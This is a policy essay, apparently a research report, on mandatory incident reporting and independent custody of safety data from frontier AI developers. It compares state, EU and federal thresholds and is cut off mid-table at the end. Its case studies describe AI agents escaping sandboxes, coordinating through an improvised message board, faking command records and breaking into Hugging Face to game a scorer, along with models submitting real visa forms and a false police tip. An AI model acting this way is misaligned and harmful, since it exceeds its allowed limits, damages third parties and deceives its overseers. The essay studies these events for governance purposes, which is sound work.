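# Mandatory reporting and independent custody of safety incident data from frontier AI developers

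## Who knows when an AI system goes wrong

Incident reporting means recording accidents and near-accidents and passing the records to people who can act on them or learn from them. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have long had formal reporting systems, and investigators there use the reports to explain single accidents and to find patterns across many. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that comparable processes for AI are only beginning to emerge, mostly because new regulation requires them. Two recurring questions in the debate about these processes are whether the law should compel AI companies to report and whether someone other than the company should keep the records.

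Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes such models as able to perform a wide range of tasks, which is too loose a definition for a statute. Legislators decide which developers a law covers by the computing power used in training, by revenue, or by both. A new Californian law places duties on AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the news outlet CNA.

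A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits set for it in a way that matters for safety. The second half makes this definition broader than that of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which requires actual harm: injury, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm separately, as "AI hazards".

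A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have become one. On 8 May 2026, for example, an OpenAI system got stuck on a spreadsheet task because the files it needed were behind web links it could not open. It tried to trick an internal server into connecting to the internet on its behalf, but failed.

A custodian is the body that holds incident records and decides, under rules, who may see them. Evidence governance is the full set of rules for collecting, keeping, checking, sharing and using evidence. At present, developers are the custodians of most evidence about frontier AI, and they write most of the rules. A breach in the summer of 2026 showed the consequences of this arrangement.

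### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs an online platform where researchers and companies publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into Hugging Face's servers while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

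The agents worked in sandboxes, closed computing environments without direct access to the internet. They shared one outside service, a package store called Artifactory, from which they could install software. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents were exploiting a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents going online when they should not have been able to.

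On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. After finding on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of it, responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, on 6 July and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at that time what the messages between agents meant.

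The agents regained internet access on 8 July through a different flaw. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next day, agents uploaded a specially built dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secret keys when they processed it. The agents used a second technique to run their own commands on the servers. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

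Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its AI-assisted monitoring flagged. Its staff fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and called in law enforcement. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face described an attack run from end to end by an autonomous agent system and admitted that it did not know which model was behind the attack.

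OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, but as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, about agents moving through OpenAI's infrastructure. Nobody connected it with the news from Hugging Face until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stashed in an account on an outside service. The responders contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, two of which it had already replaced during its own clean-up. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, so each company had held part of the evidence about the same incident.

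OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face, the victim, had done so. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* opened with this delay. OpenAI's first statement (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion, and added that OpenAI's own security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the 19 July alert, but the statement omitted the sightings in May and the 27 June alert. When executives at other AI companies pressed for details, Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sidestepped journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still running. The August report disclosed the June alert and the decision to let the test continue, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with both.

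### What only OpenAI could see

Hugging Face reconstructed a surprising amount of the attack on its own. Its forensic timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Part of the timeline came from Hugging Face's own server logs. The rest came from some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face was lucky to recover, while fighting off the intrusion, from a third party's poorly protected sandbox that the agents had used to launch the attack. Without those logs, Hugging Face would have seen the attack's effects but little of where it came from. Hugging Face also had to analyze the attack code with an openly available model on its own machines, because the safety filters on commercial AI models could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the code.

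OpenAI held the rest. It had the message board, a store of roughly 20 million files and directories, about 1.2 million of which carried the agents' messages or pieces of files they were passing around. It also had the transcripts of individual agents, including the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Its other records covered the research model's training and the history of OpenAI's own alerts, with the decisions staff made on each, and it had the research model itself.

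Three outside researchers saw the first two of these in August, when they spent six days on OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Hugging Face had referred to "the agent", in the singular, in its timeline.

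The inside evidence also changed the explanation of the motive. Hugging Face had inferred from the commands it recovered that the intruder wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI's first statement said the same. Wijk and colleagues found a stranger motive in the chains of thought. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the "flags", the strings that prove a task complete, so they hardly needed the solutions. But they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read each transcript and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route, and they went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that scorer worked. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved as set. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's targets.

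Hiding the solutions better would be the remedy if the agents were looking for them, but it would have achieved little if impossible tasks had led the agents to look for a way to fool the grader. The second explanation is probably stronger because it draws on the agents' own working text, though the investigators hedged it. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and they expected that errors remained.

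Even they could not question the research model, which OpenAI had also closed off to its own researchers, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. Yet METR's list of what an outside investigator should establish, as summarised by The Decoder, includes whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. In August OpenAI volunteered a partial answer to the first question that nobody outside the company could have found: in some training runs, models had received positive rewards after getting round obstacles by unintended means.

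### Where incident information sits today

Developers' internal logs are by far the richest source of information, but they are less complete than outsiders tend to assume. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. Most were missing some activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset partway through. Agents had faked the record of a command in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments.

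Logs are also of little use unless someone reads them. OpenAI had monitored chains of thought for some time, but mainly where its staff used models to write code, and much less in research runs like this one. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. No outsider has tested that estimate, but if it is right, OpenAI already had, as the attack developed, the information that could have prevented the break-in.

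Developers have sound reasons for not publishing such material outright. The Hugging Face files contained working credentials, unpatched flaws, and details of how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI removed the training details from the outside researchers' report as intellectual property.

Companies tell each other some things voluntarily. On 6 July, OpenAI followed an old custom among software firms and privately reported a vulnerability to JFrog, the maker of the affected product. The report gave JFrog's engineers something to patch but did not help Hugging Face, which still could not name its attacker ten days later. After 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face cooperated closely, and OpenAI began to notify the owners of other services whose accounts its agents had used. Some developers also have standing agreements to share information. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry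 body for frontier developers, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Such an agreement covers only its signatories, and what they share is not made public. In the summer of 2026, the company that most needed a warning was Hugging Face, a platform company that OpenAI had no reason to contact until it understood its own logs.

Several government offices each hold part of the information, gathered for different reasons. The police have Hugging Face's complaint. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified the European authorities, while Californian officials said the breach fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena and that other states' attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve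 its documents.

The United States had no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour as of mid-September 2026. CNA describes the rules that exist instead. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All fifty states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. Each of these rules depends on harm to a protected group, such as shareholders or consumers. An agent that escapes its sandbox during a test and harms nobody triggers none of them, so no agency opens a case.

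The main strength of the public collections is that they are open to anyone. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, mostly press articles, and its editors group them under numbered incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news stories automatically and sorts them by type of harm, sector and country. Two smaller projects also keep catalogues, AIAAIC of controversies and AVID of technical weaknesses. Readers can learn from these collections what happened, roughly when, and who complained.

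Incident databases seldom help anyone find out why an AI system went wrong. Ezell and colleagues point out that contributions are voluntary, so entries usually lack sensitive information such as chains of thought, and that none of the four projects systematically records what an analyst would need to identify causes. They say analysts need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The developer, or the business that deployed the agent, holds all of these. An editor who wrote up the Hugging Face breach on 17 July could have named only the victim. By late July the entry could also have named OpenAI, but it could have included the 27 June warning only once OpenAI chose to publish. What the databases cover also depends on what interests the press, so events that no journalist hears about go unrecorded.

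Public knowledge of incidents generally depends on somebody's choice in this way. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, the companies they had breached and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Only the other developers can check whether their own logs contain similar events.

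### Four purposes that pull apart

Agreeing that more of this information should reach outsiders is easier than deciding what a report should contain, because people want incident reports for at least four purposes: to respond to an emergency, to hold someone accountable, to learn how to prevent a repeat, and to supply evidence for policy. The alert of 27 June would have raised this difficulty if the law had obliged OpenAI to report it.

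For emergency response, OpenAI should send the report within hours, even if half of it later proves wrong. The report should go directly to anyone who might be in danger and include server names, account names and a description of the flaw. Questions of motive and blame can be left for later. On 20 July, a few matching credentials and a server name were enough to link two investigations in a single day.

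A regulator or court concerned with accountability would ask who advised continuing the run, what that person knew, and whether the company had met its obligations. It needs names, verified facts, and records that nobody could have altered in the meantime. It also needs the power to impose a penalty, and the whole process takes longer than an afternoon.

Engineers at other companies would want to know why letting the run continue looked reasonable to a competent person at the time. Perhaps alerts of that kind came every week, stopping a run was costly, or nobody had said who could order it. The person on call is the best witness to this, but has good reason to keep quiet if the account may reach a prosecutor. That is a realistic worry, since a subpoena has already been issued in Alabama. Other companies don't need the engineer's name to learn from the incident, and including it would probably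 make the account much less honest.

An account of a single incident is less useful to legislators. They need to know whether such alerts are rare or routine, whether they occur at one developer or all of them, and whether the number is rising. To find out, they need many reports sorted into the same categories, along with a count of how many tests the developers ran.

One form sent to one office would not work well for everyone who needs incident data. A useful warning includes server names, but those names would also help an attacker if the report circulated to every developer in the industry. Courts need witnesses' names, but witnesses who expect to be named will stay silent. A rule broad enough to give legislators reliable counts would flood emergency staff with trivial alerts. Designers can reduce these conflicts by splitting the record into a quick notice for those at risk, a protected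 account for investigators and a coded entry for statisticians, but then they have to decide who may move information between the parts. Engineers who suspect that the protected account will reach enforcement staff will write it more guardedly.

Building a system for reporting incidents and preserving the data follows a rough order, because each decision limits the ones after it. Legislators or regulators decide which events count. The developer notifies the right authority while a warning can still help, and preserves the logs, transcripts and model versions before routine deletion or the clean-up destroys them. A custodian holds the records under rules about who may read them. Companies and their staff need enough protection to report candidly, and enough reason to fear the consequences of not reporting. Investigators then establish what caused the serious cases, analysts look for patterns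 across the rest, and someone has to give policymakers the findings before they settle the rules.

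## Deciding which events must be reported

When the 27 June alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff, whether the company had to report to anyone depended on a reporting threshold, the test that determines which developers must report and which events they must report. Legislators have found the events much harder to define than the developers. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition of an AI "incident" had emerged as of July 2025.

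Some definitions of a reportable event cover harm, such as injuries or destroyed property. Others cover behaviour, such as an agent leaving its sandbox or deceiving its developer, whether or not anyone is harmed. A definition could also cover a capability that a developer discovers, for instance when a test shows that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. If only harm must be reported, a regulator receives few reports and can be fairly sure that each one matters. Reports about capabilities give much earlier warning, but often of harm that never occurs.

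### What each rule counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is binding law and applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The duty to report incidents has no minimum revenue, so a start-up with little revenue would also have to report incidents if it trained a large enough model.

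The act's term for a reportable event is a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
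- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

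Three of the four kinds of incident therefore require harm. The fourth, deception, counts without harm, but only if the developer connects it to a potential catastrophe. A newly discovered capability never counts as an incident, although the legislature justified incident reports in its findings partly as a way for government to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. California instead learns about capabilities when large developers send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

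New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says the act covers critical harms from frontier models, which it defines by the cost and computing power of training. The act also creates an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. The version that legislators passed in 2025 also covered cases where a model acted without a user's request, if the episode gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's, so developers cannot assume that the earlier wording still applies.

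The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, pose this risk. The act defines serious incidents by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, also has a reporting category for serious cybersecurity breaches. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

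Two bills are before Congress. Senator Jerry Moran proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report incidents, whatever their revenue. The bill uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and also has four triggers, but three of them require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, and loss of control. If Congress passed the bill, it would override the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois, so its definition would replace theirs.

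The fullest definition of misbehaviour by an AI agent is in non-binding guidance that three US federal agencies published on 16 October 2026. The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA listed ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to lawyers writing in the National Law Review, the guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to define the task or keep humans in charge. Those policies can be implicit. The full term is "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for advanced AI.

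"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page, which is known as prompt injection, it is following the attacker's instructions, and the event is an ordinary security problem. The agencies classify an event as a control incident if an AI system is the source and as a cybersecurity incident if a computer system or its information is the target, so an event can be both. A control incident also need not be digital or a break-in. For example, an agent might move machinery without permission or make a payment nobody authorised.

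Since early October, the White House has also told developers to disclose incidents, through a new unit called the Super Intelligence Force. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the unit is looking at a wider range of events than the three agencies, including hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). In mid-October, the unit had only just put an official in charge of designing the process.

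### Three events, five rules

Applying these definitions to the same events shows how they differ in practice. The Hugging Face breach is an obvious case to use. A much milder one is Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October 2026 that a model it was testing had applied for American visas.

An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model then found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted that instead. Hoefer reports that it did this 20 times across May and August. A department spokesman said staff had processed none of the applications because all of them were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted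 Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic classed this among cases with "minimal real-world impact". In its statement on the same disclosures, the White House referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

In a third, hypothetical case, an agent in a training run tries to get a file from the internet by sending a request to an internal server that might forward it. The firewall blocks the request, a monitor records the attempt, and the run continues. OpenAI's near miss of 8 May was much like this.

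If the FRONTIER Act and New York's law already applied, the results would be roughly these:

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Blocked escape attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | No, according to state officials | No | No, barring serious deception |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Unclear | Probably no | Probably no |
| EU AI Act (in force) and Code of Practice (optional) | Probably yes | Probably no | No |
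| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Yes, on the ordinary meaning of "loss of control" | Unclear | Probably no |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Yes | Probably yes | Yes, as a near miss |

California's answer on the breach surprised many people. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said it was too soon to judge it (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). By September he was arguing that Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

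Most of the officials' conclusion follows easily from the text. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the breach caused neither. Neither company described damage close to a billion dollars.

The deception clause is harder to dismiss. Some of the agents had faked command records, and many broke in to learn how to get past a scorer. Misleading the developer's checks is close to what the clause describes. The exception for tests does not obviously apply, because ExploitGym is meant to elicit the hacking of software and OpenAI had not set out to see whether the agents would deceive it. The clause also requires "materially increased catastrophic risk". KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its AI found a previously unknown vulnerability. One could argue that agents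 able to do that, and inclined to tamper with records, demonstrate a greater risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, or equally that stealing four code repositories is a very long way from 50 deaths. The officials' answer fits the second reading. The developer will usually be the first to choose between such readings, since it decides whether to file and must explain in the report why the incident qualifies.

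The injury requirement also makes the duty to report depend on luck. If the same agents had got into a hospital's network and harmed a patient by delaying an operation, California would have required a report, even though OpenAI's engineers would have had the same faults to fix.

GovAI's statement that OpenAI notified the authorities is some evidence that the breach had to be reported in Europe, though a cautious company might notify without being sure that it must. The breach fits the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, so the exemption for research before release would not obviously exempt the whole event. The visa applications came from an unreleased model and caused none of the listed harms.

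Whether the visa case must be reported under the FRONTIER Act depends on what "control" means, which the bill does not make clear. If losing control means that a model escapes its sandbox, the visa case does not count, because the model could already reach live websites. If it means that a model departs from its task, the developer lost control 20 times.

The federal practices cover the visa case more easily. The task was implicitly limited to the practice copy, and nobody told the model to go beyond it. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident, and notes that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. To disagree, a company would have to argue that 20 unprocessed forms were not "significant".

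Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal reports that its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. This case is harder to classify because the model broke no explicit rule, so the event counts only if there was an implicit rule against sending invented evidence to the police. Most people would say there was, but a definition that relies on implicit rules leaves the developer to decide afterwards what they were.

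The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. The blocked escape qualifies if a single firewall rule stood between the agent and the internet. If there were four more layers behind the firewall, a developer could reasonably say that no control incident was about to happen. SB 53 would cover the attempt only if the agent had deceived the developer, for example by disguising its traffic, and the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

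### Should near misses count?

GovAI would make reporting near misses mandatory because a failure that harms nobody can expose the same fault as a harmful one, and current rules let the harmless failure go unreported. Hoefer adds the statistical argument that a collection of near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, which a single accident cannot. The collection can also show which alarming behaviours in tests rarely lead to problems in practice. That information is as useful to developers who think outsiders overreact to test results as it is to their critics.

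The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, thinks near misses and other early warning signs should generally be shared through voluntary channels. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, a continuing mutual exchange that depends on trust, from incident reporting, a formal and usually compulsory notice from a company to an authority after a defined event.

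It gives two main reasons. If regulators define reportable events too broadly, they will receive so many reports that they miss the ones that need action. And if telling other members about a near miss can trigger a legal duty to report it, companies will share less with them. The second worry is more serious because a badly drafted duty could leave everyone knowing less than before. Legislators can partly address this by stating that sharing information with other developers does not in itself trigger a duty to report. Safe harbours, which promise to spare prompt reporters some penalties, might help with the rest.

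The Forum has an interest in the outcome, since its members would have to file the reports. It says its own sharing agreement has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but outsiders cannot check this. Its brief, published on 12 May 2026, predates the summer's events.

Much of the disagreement over near misses arises because what counts as one depends on the definition of an incident. Under a law that counts only harm, the Hugging Face breach is a near miss, and hardly anyone would leave it to voluntary reporting. Under the federal practices, the breach is a full control incident, and near misses are events like the one on 8 May. A large developer may record a great many of those, which would make the Forum's concern about volume much more convincing.

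So the definition of an incident matters more than the treatment of near misses. A compulsory near-miss rule might have brought a regulator one report about 8 May, describing a failed trick on an internal server, and the regulator would probably have done little about it. By 26 May, OpenAI's agents were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet, which meets the federal definition of a control incident. A law using that definition could have required a report more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, if OpenAI had recognised what its staff were seeing.

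*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels together. A frontier AI regulator could also combine the two, requiring a full report whenever only one safeguard kept an agent from causing a control incident, asking only for periodic counts of other near misses, and leaving the details of those to voluntary exchange. Engineers can more consistently count how many safeguards held than judge what was "reasonably foreseeable", though the count can mislead because two safeguards that depend on the same faulty server are effectively one.

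### Training, testing and internal use

The events that changed the debate in 2026 mostly happened before any customer was involved. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation. Claude models were also in an evaluation when they got into three outside organisations, as Anthropic disclosed in July. Such events also happen during internal use. While an Anthropic researcher was using the company's Mythos 5 model, it found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token, and it used one to query the agency's database without paying.

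SB 53 covers such events only in part. The legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI after deployment, but the definition of an incident has no such limit, and developers must state in a report whether the incident involved internal use. An internal event that meets one of the four definitions is therefore reportable in California. Most internal events do not qualify because the definitions cover only severe incidents. In the EU, the exemption for work before release is the more obvious obstacle to reporting.

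GovAI recommends that mandatory regimes include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. In August it called for an amendment to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach but covers little else. It excludes the visa applications, which bypassed no security controls. It would also exclude an agent that took over only OpenAI's own servers, even though OpenAI's agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory a week before they reached Hugging Face. A duty to monitor also would not by itself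 require developers to report what they find.

There is a good argument for treating tests differently, because developers provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose to find out about it before release. If every successful hack in a hacking test required a report, the developer that tested most thoroughly would look the most dangerous, and the regulator would receive thousands of expected results. SB 53 makes an exception of this kind for tests designed to elicit deception. But a broad exception for hacking tests would have exempted the most serious control incident so far from reporting, because it happened during a hacking test.

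A test's boundaries are a better basis than its purpose for deciding which events must be reported. Exploiting the software an agent was given to attack is a test result, but attacking a server outside the exercise is an incident, however realistic the exercise was meant to be. The federal definition already depends on whether an agent compromised the limits of its task. This approach requires developers to write those limits down before the run starts, and the same federal practices advise them to define each agent's intended security boundary and scope of action.

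### Open models and other people's agents

Matias and Zhang dispute two assumptions behind rules for frontier developers: that the most dangerous events will involve the largest models, and that the company that trained a model will know about them. They point out that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself between devices) that adapted its strategy as it spread. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Half of the downloaded agents were built for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

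The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to what an agent built on it may do. Matias and Zhang would look instead at the agent's autonomy, the setting in which it works and the tools it can use. They also note that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so a reporting duty placed only on developers will miss incidents there. They want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain, to the businesses that build agents and those that deploy them.

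California's legislators knew about the gap. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they narrowed the bill to answer opponents, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluding models below the computing threshold. The act's findings say that the state wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies may one day pose catastrophic risks that call for further legislation. For now, California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. The gap may affect large companies too. If Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, California would not require the company to report any accident the model caused, however serious.

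Matias and Zhang are right about the gap, but it does not count against rules for frontier developers. Those companies run the most capable models with the fewest safeguards, often in tests, and they keep the logs. A small business that has installed somebody else's agent can tell that the agent deleted the customer database, but usually not whether the model deceived anyone or compromised a control. This suggests that developers should report based on the model's behaviour, which they can observe, and businesses that deploy agents should report based on harm. Someone who runs an open model with criminal intent will not file a report under either rule. For those cases the authorities depend on victims and outside researchers, and SB 53 at least lets any member of the public report an incident.

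### Newsom's plan

In Washington on 18 November 2026, Newsom presented an 85-page plan for AI regulation, which he also offered as a template for federal law. The plan would extend California's disclosure rules to loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*. In the same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that the state was suing OpenAI over how it developed and tested its models. The state is using the breach as evidence, although its own safety law had not required OpenAI to report it.

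The simplest way to carry out this part of the plan would be to delete the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the loss-of-control clause in SB 53. Developers would then have to report the breach. They probably still wouldn't have to report the blocked escape, since the developer never lost control. The visa applications would raise the same question as under the FRONTIER Act, and California would have to decide whether a model that stays connected as intended but departs from its task is out of control. Adopting the federal definition of a control incident would settle most of that and let developers use the same terms under state and federal law.

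A plan takes effect only if legislators act on it. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. They replaced it with an annual report in which the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature. The statute also sets the definition of an incident. A week before Newsom's speech, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, listed several tasks California had not finished, including making sure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

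### Signs of a badly set threshold

Legislatures are unlikely to get the threshold right at the first attempt, so regulators need ways to tell whether it is too high or too low. If it is too high, they learn about serious events from newspapers. By this measure, California's threshold was too high in its first year. The public heard about the Hugging Face breach from the victim, and about the visa applications from Anthropic, which disclosed them although SB 53 did not require it to. Subpoenas and lawsuits about events that never appeared in an incident report also suggest that a threshold is too high.

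If a developer has reported no events, a regulator can't tell from that alone whether nothing went wrong or whether the developer left out events it should have reported. To find out, an outside auditor could sample the events the developer had considered and judged not reportable, and count how many a regulator would have wanted to see. The decision of 27 June to let OpenAI's test continue would have been in such a sample.

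A reporting threshold that is too low produces many reports that nobody acts on. Anthropic's October disclosures describe a kind of event that such a threshold might capture. Several Claude models used free link-shortening services, which got around a length limit that Anthropic places on some of its web tools to protect against prompt injection. Each use was literally an uninstructed action that defeated a security measure, and only the word "significant" in the federal definition excludes such events. If a rule dropped that word, a developer running large-scale tests might have to file thousands of reports about shortened links.

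The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will interpret vague reporting criteria differently, making their reports impossible to compare. If one developer reports 50 control incidents in a year and a similar one reports two, the difference may be due entirely to how their lawyers interpret "significant". Before a rule takes effect, a regulator could test for this by giving several developers the same 20 written cases and asking which they would report. The drafters could then use the cases on which the developers disagreed to identify wording that needs revision.

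The number of reports also depends on how hard a company looks for incidents. SB 53's duty to report begins when a developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic did not discover July's false police tip until 28 September. A company with poor monitoring discovers less and so owes fewer reports, and a low reporting threshold makes good monitoring more expensive. A falling count could therefore mean that models are behaving better, that developers have stopped looking, or that training has taught models to misbehave only where no monitor will catch them. OpenAI's proposal covers a narrow list of events, but it would make monitoring compulsory. That would help to separate these explanations, particularly if developers also had to state how many agent runs they had monitored and how closely.

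## Notifying the right authority in time

A developer that recognises a reportable event must then determine whom to tell and how quickly. California allows 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in its final form on 27 March 2026, will allow 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure from California's law.

| Rule | First report due | Recipient | Follow-up | Penalty |
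|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Optional amended report | Up to $1 million |
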